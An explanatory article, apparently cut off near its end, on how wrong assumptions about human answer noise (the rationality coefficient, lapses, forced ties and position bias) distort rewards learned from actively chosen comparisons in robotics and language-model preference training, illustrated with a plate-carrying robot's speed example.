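# Wrong Models of Human Noise as a Source of Bias in Actively Learned Rewards

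## How a reward is learned from chosen comparisons

Preference-based reward learning methods infer what a person wants from their choices. A machine shows someone two options, the person picks one, and an algorithm adjusts a numerical score, called the reward, so that the options the person likes score higher. Engineers use these methods to teach robots how to move. They also use them to train language models on people's judgments of the models' answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the active version, the machine also chooses which two options to show next so that it needs fewer comparisons.

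People do not always pick the option they prefer. They misread, lose interest, press the wrong button or cannot tell the options apart. Every method that learns a reward from comparisons therefore contains a noise model, an assumed rule that turns the difference in reward between two options into a probability of each answer. The rule is usually a crude guess about people, and if it is wrong, the learned reward can be wrong too. Active learning adds a complication because the same rule also helps decide which questions the person is asked.

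### The loop, one step at a time

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used comparisons because people find it hard to demonstrate a good motion on a robot arm with many joints, or to give one a numerical score. Comparisons are easy to answer, but each answer gives at most one bit of information, which is a reason to choose them carefully. A system may need thousands of them, as Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*.

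*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that picks up plates from a kitchen table. The robot has to learn how fast its user wants it to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second.

**The reward.** Most of this literature starts from a reward that is linear in features. A feature is a number the machine can compute for any option, and the reward is a weighted sum of features:

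R(option) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

The machine knows the features and has to learn the weights. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses four features in a simulated coffee-carrying task: the mug's distance from a laptop, its distance from a person, its height above the table and how upright it stays. The form also covers much larger systems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes reward models for text whose features are a language model's internal representation of an answer, which is 4,096 numbers for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

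Suppose the plate robot's user has a favourite speed s, and the reward for moving at speed v falls with the square of the difference between v and s: R(v) = −(v − s)²/4. Multiplied out, this is a weighted sum of two features, v/2 and −v²/4, with weights s and 1, plus a constant that is the same for every speed. The constant drops out of any comparison because, as Liu and colleagues note, comparisons reveal only differences in reward. The robot therefore has one unknown, s. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose it starts with four candidates for s, 2, 4, 6 and 8 m/s, each with a probability of 25%.

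The robot offers a choice between 6 m/s and 4 m/s. A question of this form is a comparison query, and its important property is the reward difference, which is the reward of the first option minus that of the second. Here the difference is s − 5, which gives −3, −1, 1 and 3 for the four candidates.

**The answer and the update.** The user picks 6. Bayes' rule now tells the robot to multiply the old probability of each candidate by the probability that a user of that kind would have given this answer, and then to rescale so that the total is 100%:

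new P(w) ∝ P(answer | query, w) × old P(w)

Under the most common noise model, users who favour 2, 4, 6 and 8 m/s would pick the faster option with probabilities of about 5%, 27%, 73% and 95%. Rescaled to sum to 100%, these give the four candidates probabilities of 2%, 13%, 37% and 48%. The user probably favours a higher speed, but may favour a lower one and have chosen the faster option by mistake.

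**The next query.** An acquisition rule scores every available question, the robot asks the one with the highest score, and the loop repeats with the updated probabilities. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so nearly everyone picks one question at a time. In practice the candidate rewards are a large sample of weight vectors drawn from the current distribution, rather than four speeds. Bıyık and colleagues searched a pool of 500,000 random questions in their simulations. The loop ends when the budget runs out, though the version by Bıyık and colleagues can also end earlier, if no remaining question is worth the effort of answering. Zhou and Biyik run the same loop with a neural network in place of the weighted sum, tracking uncertainty along 200 directions in the network's parameters and asking 60 questions.

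### From reward difference to choice probability

The figures of 5%, 27%, 73% and 95% came from the logistic choice model:

P(first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × reward difference))

Statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, while roboticists tend to call it Boltzmann-rational or noisily rational. The rationality coefficient β (beta) sets how steeply the choice probability rises with the reward difference. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that the person answers at random when β = 0 and always picks the better option in the limit of infinite β. The inverse of β is the temperature, although some papers use that name for β itself.

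| Reward difference | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 52% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 62% | 82% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 95% |
| 3 | 82% | 95% | 99.99% |

When two options have equal rewards, each is chosen with probability 1/2, whatever the value of β. At that point, the slope of the choice probability with respect to the reward difference is β/4. The formula depends only on the product of β and the reward difference, so doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward. This ambiguity matters when a system tries to learn both β and the rewards.

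One argument for the logistic curve is that it has the highest entropy among all patterns of choice that earn a given average reward, so it assumes the least beyond that average. It still makes strong assumptions, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, the choice probability depends only on the reward difference, and answers are independent from one pair to the next. The book adds that real preferences often violate these assumptions.

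Several variants change only the curve that relates the difference in reward to the probability of each choice. The probit model assumes that the person perceives each option's reward with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) error and picks the option that seems better. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) uses this model. Its curve is very similar to the logistic curve, but people choose a much worse option less often under it.

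The lapse form adds a fixed chance λ that the person answers at random, however obvious the choice: P(first option) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) × the logistic probability. With λ at 10%, the person answers even the easiest question wrong one time in twenty.

An indifference threshold is the smallest reward difference that the person can notice or cares about. Bıyık and colleagues include one in a model that lets the person give a third answer, "About Equal". At the setting they used in simulation, a person facing an exact tie gives that answer 46% of the time.

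### Scoring the next question

Three acquisition rules recur in this literature. All three use p̄(a), the average of the noise model's probability of answer a over the candidates, weighted by their current probabilities.

Volume removal, which Sadigh and colleagues brought to comparison queries, looks at how much probability an answer strips away before rescaling. A candidate that gave the answer a 5% chance loses 95% of its weight, and one that gave it 95% loses only 5%. The score is the expected loss:

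volume removal = 1 − Σₐ p̄(a)²

Uncertainty sampling picks the question whose answer is hardest to predict. The usual measure is the entropy of the predicted answer, in bits:

predictive entropy = −Σₐ p̄(a) log₂ p̄(a)

Expected information gain is the average reduction in uncertainty about the reward that the assumed model predicts from the question. Computing it directly would mean working out a new distribution over rewards for every possible answer to every possible question. Houlsby and colleagues use an equivalent form that needs only the entropies of answers:

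expected information gain = predictive entropy − average over candidates of the entropy of that candidate's answer

The subtracted term is the unpredictability that would remain if the robot already knew the reward. Bıyık and colleagues interpret it as the person's own uncertainty when answering. The scores below are for the plate robot at the start, with four equally likely candidates and β = 1.

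| Question (m/s) | Volume removal | Predictive entropy | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 or 4.9 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.009 |
| 6 or 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 9 or 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 9 or 7 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.21 |

The top three questions all split the candidates evenly, so volume removal and predictive entropy score them the same. This property underlies the best-known failure of volume removal. Information gain scores the questions differently, because a user of any of the four kinds would choose almost at random between 5.1 and 4.9 but be almost certain of the choice between 9 and 1.

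According to Zhou and Biyik, the most common score for choosing questions with neural-network rewards is disagreement, which means training several networks on the same answers and asking the question on which their predictions differ most.

### When the person does not fit the model

In *APReL*, a software library for this kind of learning, Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) draw the loop with separate boxes for the real human and the assumed model of the human. The real human only answers questions, while the model supplies P(answer | query, w), which appears in the update and in all three of the scores above.

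A model of the human is misspecified when no setting of its free parameters can reproduce the real human's pattern of answers. How easily this happens depends on which parameters the designer has fixed, and designers very often fix β. Ghosal and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that papers often leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or pick a constant by rule of thumb and use it for every type of feedback. Bıyık and colleagues write their main choice model without β and mention only in an appendix that a system could learn it. Merker and colleagues let β vary by feature, but they still give every feature the same value by default.

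A wrong noise model can do three kinds of damage, which need separate names because a remedy for one may not fix the others.

**Bias** means that the estimate converges on the wrong value, however many answers the robot collects. Suppose the user's favourite speed is 6 m/s and their β is 0.5, while the robot assumes β = 1 and now considers every speed from 0 to 10. The robot repeatedly asks "6 or 4?", and the user picks 6 in 62% of the answers. Under the robot's model, 62% corresponds to a reward difference of 0.5, so the estimate converges on 5.5 m/s. If the robot had repeatedly asked "9 or 7?" instead, the same user would have picked 9 in 27% of the answers, and the estimate would have converged on 7 m/s. The robot's model is misspecified because no single favourite speed fits both percentages.

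Given unlimited data from a fixed mix of queries, a misspecified model settles on a reward called the pseudo-true reward. This reward depends on the mix, as the two answers of 5.5 and 7 show, so the choice of questions affects bias as well as speed. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) makes the related point that when a language model stands in for a human judge, its errors can balance out over a reference set of comparisons and then stop balancing once active selection changes the set.

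**Overconfidence** means that the distribution over rewards is narrower than the answers justify. After the user's first answer, which picked 6 over 4, the two slow candidates together kept 16% of the probability with β = 1. A robot that assumes β = 3 would leave them 2% after the same answer. Ghosal and colleagues argue that, in general, the distribution concentrates on fewer reward functions as the assumed β rises. An overconfident robot has little reason to hedge or to keep asking questions.

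An estimate can be unbiased and still overconfident. If a tired user's mistakes come in runs but the model treats each answer as independent, the estimate can be centred on the right speed while its calculated uncertainty is far too small.

**Wasted queries** are questions that give the robot less information than others it could have asked. Suppose the robot can ask only "5.1 or 4.9?" or "9 or 7?", and assumes β = 20. It calculates an expected information gain of 0.72 bits for the first question and 0.29 for the second, so it asks the first. If the user's β is really 1, the first question yields 0.009 bits and the second 0.21. The robot has chosen a near-tie query, one whose options have almost equal reward for the person who answers, and has lost more than nine-tenths of the available information. If the robot updated its beliefs correctly, a wasted query would leave them sound and waste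 only the user's time. But here the robot also uses the wrong β in the update, so it treats an answer that was nearly a coin toss as strong evidence about the user's favourite speed.

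## What a wrong rationality coefficient does to the reward estimate

In the last example, a wrong β made the robot ask a poor question and then misread the answer. To isolate the misreading, suppose a designer fixes the questions in advance, the logistic curve describes the user correctly, and only the assumed β is wrong. The harm to the reward estimate then depends mostly on whether its overall scale is free to change.

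### A free scale absorbs the error

Because doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward, a robot that assumes β = 1 for a user whose β is 0.5 can match the user's answers exactly by halving every reward. The maximum-likelihood reward, meaning the one that makes the observed answers most probable, does this automatically. Given unlimited answers,

learned weights = (true β / assumed β) × true weights

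For any given set of answers, however small, doubling the assumed β halves every estimated weight and has no other effect, so the robot still ranks the options in the same order.

The plate robot converged on 5.5 or 7 m/s instead of the correct 6 because its designer had fixed the weight on the feature −v²/4 at 1, which left the reward with no free scale. If the robot asks both questions and learns both weights, it can fit the user's 62% and 27% exactly with weights of 3 and 0.5. The ratio of these weights is the user's favourite speed, 6 m/s.

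Skalse and Abate (2024) report a similar result in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* for systems that learn by watching what people do. With unlimited data, the learned reward ranks all policies (complete rules for acting) in the right order, however wrong β is. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this remains true even if β depends on the person's reward function.

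But a single rescaling of the reward can correct a wrong β only if β is the same for all of one person's choices. A user who answers questions about speed with β = 2 and questions about tilt with β = 0.5 will seem to care four times as much about speed, relative to tilt, as they really do.

From error-free answers, the robot could learn which of two options is better but not by how much. It infers the size of the difference from the noise. If β is 1, a user who picks one option 73% of the time must value it 1 unit more than the other. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that logistic comparisons with a known β determine these sizes, and stress that the result relies on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data.

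### When the scale matters

Some decisions depend on the size of the reward. Suppose that moving at 6 m/s instead of 4 m/s is worth 1 unit to the user and causes 0.7 units of battery wear. If the robot's estimate of the reward is half the true value, it calculates a gain of only 0.5, which is less than the wear, so it stays at 4 m/s.

Language-model training has the same problem. The usual method maximises the learned reward minus λ times the model's divergence from a reference model. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(reward/λ) and rescales, so halving the rewards has the same effect as doubling λ. If the reference model is equally likely to give either of two answers whose rewards differ by 1, and λ is 1, the trained model should give the better answer 73% of the time. Halving the rewards lowers this to 62%.

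Designers can remove the ambiguity between β and the rewards by requiring the weight vector to have length 1. But the weights then cannot shrink or grow to compensate for a wrong β, so their proportions may change instead.

In this example, two features have true weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and the user's β is 1. Each question varies only one feature, by one unit. The user correctly answers 65% of the questions that vary the first feature and 69% of those that vary the second. The table shows the pseudo-true weights, which are the weights a robot would settle on if it had unlimited answers.

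| Assumed β | Equal numbers of both questions | Three questions on feature 1 for each one on feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.61 and 0.79 | 0.84 and 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.60 and 0.80 | 0.60 and 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.35 and 0.94 | 0.23 and 0.97 |

With an assumed β of 3, weights of length 1 predict too few mistakes. The true weights would predict 86% and 92% correct answers, and the best-fitting weights of length 1 put less weight on the first feature than the true weights do. Without the length constraint, the robot would have learned weights of 0.20 and 0.27, which are in the right proportion.

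If the robot assumes a β of 1/3, the error is tiny when the two kinds of question are equally common, but otherwise the robot puts too much weight on the feature it asks about most.

### Ten answers and a prior

Real systems often have few answers and start from a prior, which assigns a probability to each reward function before any answers arrive. Suppose the robot asks the same question ten times and only two reward functions are possible, one giving a reward difference of +0.5 for that question and the other −0.5. If the first is true and the user's β is 1, each answer has a 62% chance of being right. At least six of the ten answers will then favour the wrong reward function about 13% of the time.

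Suppose this happens and the answers split 6–4 against the truth. Four answers on each side cancel out. Each of the remaining two multiplies the odds on the wrong hypothesis by exp(assumed β / 2). If the hypotheses started out equally likely, the odds are now exp(assumed β) to 1:

- With an assumed β of 1, the robot gives the wrong hypothesis a probability of 73%.
- With an assumed β of 10, it gives the wrong hypothesis a probability of 99.995%.

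The robot that assumes a rationality coefficient of 1 has been unlucky, but its confidence is appropriate. When the answers of a user with that coefficient split 6–4, the majority is right 73% of the time. The robot that assumes a coefficient of 10 puts the chance that the majority is wrong at about 1 in 22,000.

Both robots favour the same hypothesis because the prior treated the two hypotheses equally. Suppose instead that both had good reason to give the true hypothesis a prior probability of 90%. After the same ten answers, the robot that assumes β = 1 would give it a probability of 77%, while the robot that assumes β = 10 would give it 0.04%.

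A β that is too low, by contrast, makes a bad prior last longer. If the prior gives the wrong hypothesis 90% probability, a robot that assumes β = 1 needs about 20 answers on average before it favours the correct one, while a robot that assumes β = 0.1 needs about 180.

### Is it safer to guess low?

Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who cannot estimate β accurately to guess too low rather than too high. They support this advice with three propositions, some more convincing than others.

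According to the first proposition, if a person never makes a mistake, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever finite β the robot assumes, so a low β would do no harm. The proof omits the denominator of the choice formula, and the claim is not true in general. When the plate robot's user picked 6 m/s over 4, the leading candidate was a favourite speed of 8, because a user who favours 8 has a stronger preference between those two speeds. A perfect user who favours 6 would have given the same answer, and 8 would still have led at any positive β. Further questions can correct this. If the same user then picks 7 over 9, a robot that assumes β = 1 makes 6 its leading candidate. The proposition does hold for two equal and opposite hypotheses like those above.

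The second proposition is the earlier claim that confidence rises with the assumed β. The proof assumes a uniform prior and covers only the extremes, β = 0 and β approaching infinity. Between them, confidence can rise and then fall. Suppose the plate robot has narrowed the favourite speed to 6 or 8 m/s, with equal probability, and the user picks 6 over 4. The probability of 8 is 50% at β = 0, 57% at β = 1, 51% at β = 3, and 50% again in the limit, where the user's answer is certain under both candidates.

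The pattern can also fail when the prior is unequal. In the ten-answer example, if the prior puts 90% on the true hypothesis, raising the assumed β from 0 to 2.2 lowers the robot's confidence in that hypothesis from 90% to 50%. Raising β further makes the robot increasingly sure of the wrong hypothesis.

The third proposition is the most secure. If the person makes a mistake, the probability of that answer under the true reward is at most exp(−assumed β × the reward lost), whatever the prior. When the person gives up 1 unit of reward in a comparison, this probability is 27% at β = 1, 5% at β = 3 and 0.005% at β = 10. However, the robot's belief also depends on how well rival rewards explain the answer. If the answer is also a mistake under a rival reward, its probability under that reward falls too.

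The argument for guessing low is therefore strongest when the prior is roughly uniform and mistakes are common. It does not apply to decisions that depend on the reward's scale, or to an uneven mix of questions like the one in the table.

### What happened in the gridworlds

Ghosal and colleagues also tested the advice in simulation. A simulated person guided an agent around a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours. The reward assigned a value to each colour, and the four values formed a vector of length 1. The researchers approximated the set of all such rewards with 1,000 points so they could compute the robot's beliefs exactly. The robot received five randomly selected pieces of feedback instead of choosing its own questions. Each piece was a demonstration of a route, a comparison of two routes, or a signal to stop.

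The experiment compared three robots. The default robot used β = 1, the fitted robot used a β estimated from separate calibration tasks, and the oracle robot used the true value. The main measure was normalised regret, which is 0 if acting on the learned reward does as well as acting on the true one, and 1 if it does no better than acting at random.

When the simulated person was much noisier than the default robot assumed, the fitted robot had clearly lower regret than the default and performed about as well as the oracle. When the person was more reliable than assumed, the default robot did about as well as the others. This asymmetry is the main evidence for guessing a low rationality coefficient.

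The one exception was that when the default β was too low, the learned reward values were further from the true ones by mean squared error, even though regret barely changed. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to the fact that adding a constant to a reward can leave behaviour the same. Averaging is another likely cause, because a low β leaves the robot's belief spread over many vectors of length 1, and their average is shorter than 1 even if it points in the right direction. The error would then be mainly in scale, which matters little for choosing a route but could matter for the battery decision above.

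### Why fitting β helps with some biases

People also make systematic errors, which do not look like random noise around the right answer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated such errors by changing parts of the calculation a rational planner would use. Ghosal and colleagues adopted three of them:

- A myopic person gives too little weight to later rewards.
- A person with extremal bias attends to the most intense moment of a route instead of its total reward.
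- An optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes, and a pessimist underestimates it.

In each case, the simulated person chose with β = 1 according to the distorted values, and the robot had no information about the distortion. When learning from demonstrations, the fitted robot did better than the default robot with myopia and extremal bias, but not with optimism. With moderate myopia and extremal bias together, average regret was 0.37 for the default robot, 0.11 for the fitted robot and 0.05 for an oracle given the exact biases.

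To find out why, the researchers checked whether the best-fitting β stayed the same when the person's reward changed, and whether an unbiased but noisy person with any of the candidate rewards would behave much like the biased one. For myopia, the best β was stable and some candidate rewards produced similar behavior. For optimism, the best β varied more, and no candidate reward produced similar behavior at the strongest levels of optimism.

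A plausible explanation is that myopia shrinks the differences in value that the person sees between actions, which looks much like a lower β. Optimism changes where the person thinks an action will lead, so they may make the same wrong choice repeatedly. Changing β makes choices more or less random but cannot reverse which action the person favours.

A stable β and a close fit are still not enough to identify the reward. Under very strong myopia, the fitted robot had both but did worse than the oracle, because nearly all the candidate rewards explained the person's behaviour equally well.

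Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic about both myopia and optimism. They prove that a tiny error in the assumptions about how much a person discounts the future, or about the effects of actions, can lead to a very wrong reward. Their theorems concern the worst case over a very broad class of rewards, and they note that restricting the class might help. The gridworlds had only four reward values to learn, which may be why fitting β worked so well there.

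Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as merely noisy could leave the robot with worse beliefs than its prior. Their robot assumed β = 10, and their measure penalized confident errors heavily, so some of the damage may have come from the high β. Results from Ghosal and colleagues also suggest that assuming too high a β does harm. With myopic demonstrations, lowering the assumed β from 1 to 0.5 brought the default robot closer to the fitted one, and raising β to 5 made the default robot worse.

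Comparisons avoid part of this problem. Ghosal and colleagues observe that someone comparing two completed routes does not need to predict where any action will lead, so this kind of optimism should not affect the answer. Myopia can still affect it if the person gives too little weight to the later part of each route. Fitting β also helped with myopic comparisons, although even the oracle could recover the reward well only over a narrower range of myopia.

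### Fixed and fitted temperatures in recent training

Recent work suggests that small errors in β may be harmless. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested an algorithm that assumes a temperature of 1 on simulated answers with higher temperatures. A temperature of 1.1 made no difference to performance in a gridworld, but a temperature of 2 reduced it. At a temperature of 2, the simulated person correctly answers only 75% of the time a comparison they would get right 90% of the time at a temperature of 1. Noisier answers also carry less information, so the wrong assumption may account for only part of the drop in performance.

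If the rewards have a free scale, engineers can correct that scale after training. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fits a separate temperature to each trained reward model, using 11,026 comparisons held out for the purpose. Dividing every reward difference by its model's temperature makes the predicted probabilities more realistic but cannot change which answer the model ranks higher.

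Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the scale harder to separate from the rest of training. DPO trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and its formula has a coefficient also called β. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that this coefficient equals the penalty λ multiplied by the annotators' rationality coefficient. Trying different values of DPO's β therefore cannot reveal how noisy the annotators are unless something else fixes the scale of the reward.

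The DPO coefficient also changes the size of each training step. In one of Kruzhilov's experiments, two runs with different coefficients and learning rates had nearly identical losses on held-out comparisons. This is possible because the loss depends only on the product of the coefficient and the preference margin. But one model had moved about three times as far from the reference model as the other, and their win rates on a standard test differed by about 14 percentage points.

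Other researchers let the coefficient vary during training. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes an earlier method, β-DPO, that raises it for batches in which the model already clearly separates preferred answers from rejected ones. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes another, ε-DPO, that adjusts it for each example. Both methods use the coefficient to control training without directly measuring how reliable the annotators are.

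*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to modelling the annotators. It learns a distribution of coefficients, on the grounds that people express some preferences more strongly than others. Compared with a fixed value of 0.1, this improved overall performance by 11.2 points on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. The gains were largest on datasets where the method inferred more variation in preference strength, and where a single rescaling would therefore help least. But learning the distribution can also change the average coefficient, and hence the size of the training steps, so the improvement may not come entirely from a better model of human noise.

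## Lapses, indifference and other errors in the form of the noise model

A wrong β stretches or squeezes the logistic curve, and rescaling the reward can compensate if its scale is free. An error in the shape of the curve is harder to correct by rescaling because it distorts small and large reward differences by different proportions.

The distortion is easiest to see in log-odds. These are the natural logarithm of the probability of picking the first option divided by the probability of picking the second. In the logistic model, the log-odds equal β times the reward difference, so a robot that assumes β = 1 converts percentages of answers straight into reward differences. The table shows what such a robot would learn, given unlimited answers to one question, from three users who do not follow the logistic curve:

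- The probit user makes Gaussian errors, with a curve as steep at a tie as the logistic curve with β = 1.
- The lapsing user follows the logistic curve with β = 1 but answers at random 4% of the time.
- The indifferent user often sees no difference between the options and flips a coin. At an exact tie, this happens 67% of the time.

| True reward difference | Learned from probit user | Learned from lapsing user | Learned from indifferent user |
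|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3.47 | 2.66 | 2.15 |
| 6 | 9.37 | 3.78 | 5.05 |

The probit and lapsing users mislead the robot mainly on easy questions, where one option is much better. The indifferent user causes the largest proportional error near a tie.

### Probit and logistic tails

Random errors of perception can produce the logistic curve as well as the probit curve, as Benavoli (2024) explains in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*. The curve is logistic when the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided, instead of a Gaussian one.

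At a reward difference of 1, the probit user in the table picks the better option 73.5% of the time and a logistic user 73.1%. At a difference of 6, the probit user makes a mistake about once in 12,000 answers and the logistic user about once in 400. Few datasets contain enough answers to easy questions to show this gap in error rates. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) reports that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice.

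The choice of curve has more effect on how a robot reacts to a surprising answer. At a difference of 6, a mistake is about 29 times less probable under the probit curve, so a robot that assumes this curve changes its beliefs more after a single mistake.

### Lapses on easy questions

Suppose a question has log-odds of 6. A user who never lapses would answer it wrongly 0.25% of the time. If the user lapses 4% of the time, half of those random answers are wrong, and the error rate becomes

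0.04/2 + 0.96 × 0.25% ≈ 2.2%

A logistic fit that ignores lapses attributes all these errors to the reward. A 2.2% error rate corresponds to log-odds of about 3.8, so the fit underestimates the true value by more than a third. The learned log-odds cannot exceed 3.9, however large the true difference is.

Near a tie, the same lapse rate makes the curve only 4% flatter, so the slope ratio (true steepness at a tie divided by assumed steepness) is 0.96. A robot that asks both easy and hard questions therefore gets the trade-offs wrong. If a coffee robot's user has log-odds of 6 on a question about the laptop and 0.5 on a question about the mug's height, the first difference matters 12 times as much as the second, but the robot would learn a ratio of about 8.

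One lapse can distort a fit much more when data are limited. *The psychometric function I*, by Wichmann and Hill, gives an example from vision research, where experimenters fit similar curves to people's ability to detect a faint stimulus. An observer has completed 299 of 300 trials, and the fitted curve has a slope of 1.045. On the last trial, an easy one, the observer blinks and guesses wrong, and the slope falls to 0.560. If the fit includes a lapse rate, the slope stays close to its earlier value, at 1.062.

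The fit reacts so strongly because it maximises the log probability of the answers, which falls steeply when the model gives an answer a probability near zero. The fit can make the mistake more probable only by flattening the whole curve. A Bayesian robot has the same problem. If it is comparing two equal and opposite reward functions, a single wrong answer where the model put the log-odds of the right one at 6 multiplies the odds on the wrong reward function by about 400. Allowing for a 4% lapse rate reduces this factor to 44.

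People rarely lapse in perception experiments. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* assumes a lapse rate of 2% and describes such errors as occurring less than 5% of the time. Wichmann and Hill allow a fitted rate of up to 6%, but they count only wrong answers, so their limit corresponds to 12% of answers being given at random.

A lapse rate measured in one setting may be wrong in another. Observers in a laboratory, for example, may be more careful than paid annotators. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) models people who choose how much effort to spend on a judgment, and predicts that lapses become rarer as the stakes rise. As incentives rose across four levels, the fitted error rate on the easiest questions fell from about 21% to 1%.

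A person with low sensitivity can get even the easiest available question wrong, so *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* reserves the term "lapse" for errors that would persist however easy the question became. In reward learning, a user with a low β would also get easy questions wrong, and the robot needs questions with a wide range of reward differences to tell a low β from lapses.

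Active learning makes lapses harder to measure. *Psychophysical measurements in children* notes that procedures that adapt each question to earlier answers typically gather little information about performance on very easy questions, where lapses show. Wichmann and Hill reported that letting the lapse rate vary nearly eliminated the bias. Prins, in *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, could not replicate this result and found significant biases, which were worst when an adaptive method had chosen the stimuli. If the method had assumed the wrong lapse rate while choosing them, estimating the rate afterwards did not remove the bias and could increase it.

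### Indifference and forced answers

Benavoli takes the indifference threshold from a 1956 model by the psychologist Duncan Luce. If the robot requires an answer, a person who sees no difference between two options has to guess, and the simplest assumption is that they choose each with equal probability.

Suppose the plate robot's user has a threshold of 1. The reward difference between 6 m/s and 4 m/s is the user's favourite speed minus 5, so any user whose favourite lies between 4 and 6 chooses either speed with equal probability. If the robot keeps asking this question, its estimate converges on 5 m/s for all of these users. Easy questions, such as those with a reward difference of 3, are unaffected because the difference is well above the threshold.

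A softer version makes ties more likely as the options get closer. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use a model from 1967 with a parameter θ that controls how readily people call a tie. With d for the reward difference, the probabilities are:

P(first is better) = 1 / (1 + θ exp(−d))

P(second is better) = 1 / (1 + θ exp(d))

The remaining probability goes to "equal". At an exact tie, the probability of "equal" is (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), or 67% when θ = 5. In the model by Bıyık and colleagues, users gave the third answer 46% of the time at a tie, which corresponds to a θ of about 2.7.

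If people have to choose and flip a coin whenever they would have said "equal", half of the tie probability goes to each option. A logistic model fitted to unlimited answers of this kind learns

learned difference = log [(c + exp(d)) / (c + exp(−d))], where c = (θ + 1/θ)/2

The learned difference has the right sign but is always too small. The shortfall grows with d but never exceeds log c, which is 0.22 for θ = 2, 0.96 for θ = 5 and 1.6 for θ = 10. The proportional shortfall is greatest near a tie. With θ = 5, the robot learns 56% of a very small difference and 84% of a difference of 6.

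The formula is correct if the coin-flip assumption holds, but the size of the effect in practice is uncertain. When Liu, Ge and Zhu trained neural networks on simulated answers, ignoring ties increased the average error in reward differences by only 0.02 to 0.04. They also asked two language models to find ties in a dataset of more than 160,000 pairs of chatbot answers. One found 847 ties and the other 3,553, so at most about 2% of the pairs were judged ties. With θ = 5, even a reward difference of 3 would produce a tie 19% of the time, so 5 looks far too high for those two models. People may call ties more readily. On Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two chatbots, 31% of the votes in one dataset were ties.

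Liu, Ge and Zhu also tested a correction for data without ties. With θ = 5, it raised a small model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from 53% to 60%. But their algorithm, as described, enlarges each reward difference before computing the loss, which should make the learned differences even smaller. The gain may therefore come from a change in the effective size of the training steps, like the one Kruzhilov found with DPO's coefficient. Letting people answer "about equal" avoids the forced guesses.

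### A lean towards one option

Some people favour the option on the left, the one they saw first or the one marked as the default. The simplest model adds a constant b to the log-odds:

log-odds of picking the first option = b + β × reward difference

If the user leans toward the first option by a constant b, they pick each option half the time when the reward difference is −b/β instead of 0. With b = 0.4 and β = 1, the first option can be worse by 0.4 and still be chosen half the time. For a noisier user with β = 0.5, it can be worse by 0.8, so the same lean does more harm. The lean matters most near a tie, where it can reverse the majority. On easy questions, it only makes a large majority slightly larger or smaller.

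Suppose the plate robot always shows the faster speed first to a user who favours 6 m/s, with b = 0.4 and β = 1. On the question "6 or 4?", the log-odds are 1.4 instead of 1, and the estimate converges on 6.4 m/s. If the robot randomises the order, the lean favours each speed half the time. The user then picks 6 in 72.4% of answers, and the estimate converges on 5.96 m/s.

Randomising cancels the lean to first order, so the remaining error depends on b² and is small when b is small. The apparent tie returns to zero, but the curve is slightly flatter there, by about 4% in this example. The averaged curve is the same as the one that forced ties produce, with b in place of log θ, so a strong lean still shrinks small differences substantially.

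An exact correction is possible if the robot has enough answers in both orders. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) computes the log-odds for each order and averages them. For the plate robot this gives (1.4 + 0.6)/2 = 1, and the estimate is 6 m/s.

Neither method works if the lean follows the option instead of its position. If annotators favour longer answers regardless of quality, the longer answer has the same advantage on the left and on the right, and the learned reward includes length. An active learner can create a similar problem by always marking its current best guess as the default, because a lean toward the default then counts as evidence for that guess.

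### Noise that varies between people and questions

A single curve can also fail because β varies between people. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The steepness of their individual curves ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, a factor of six.

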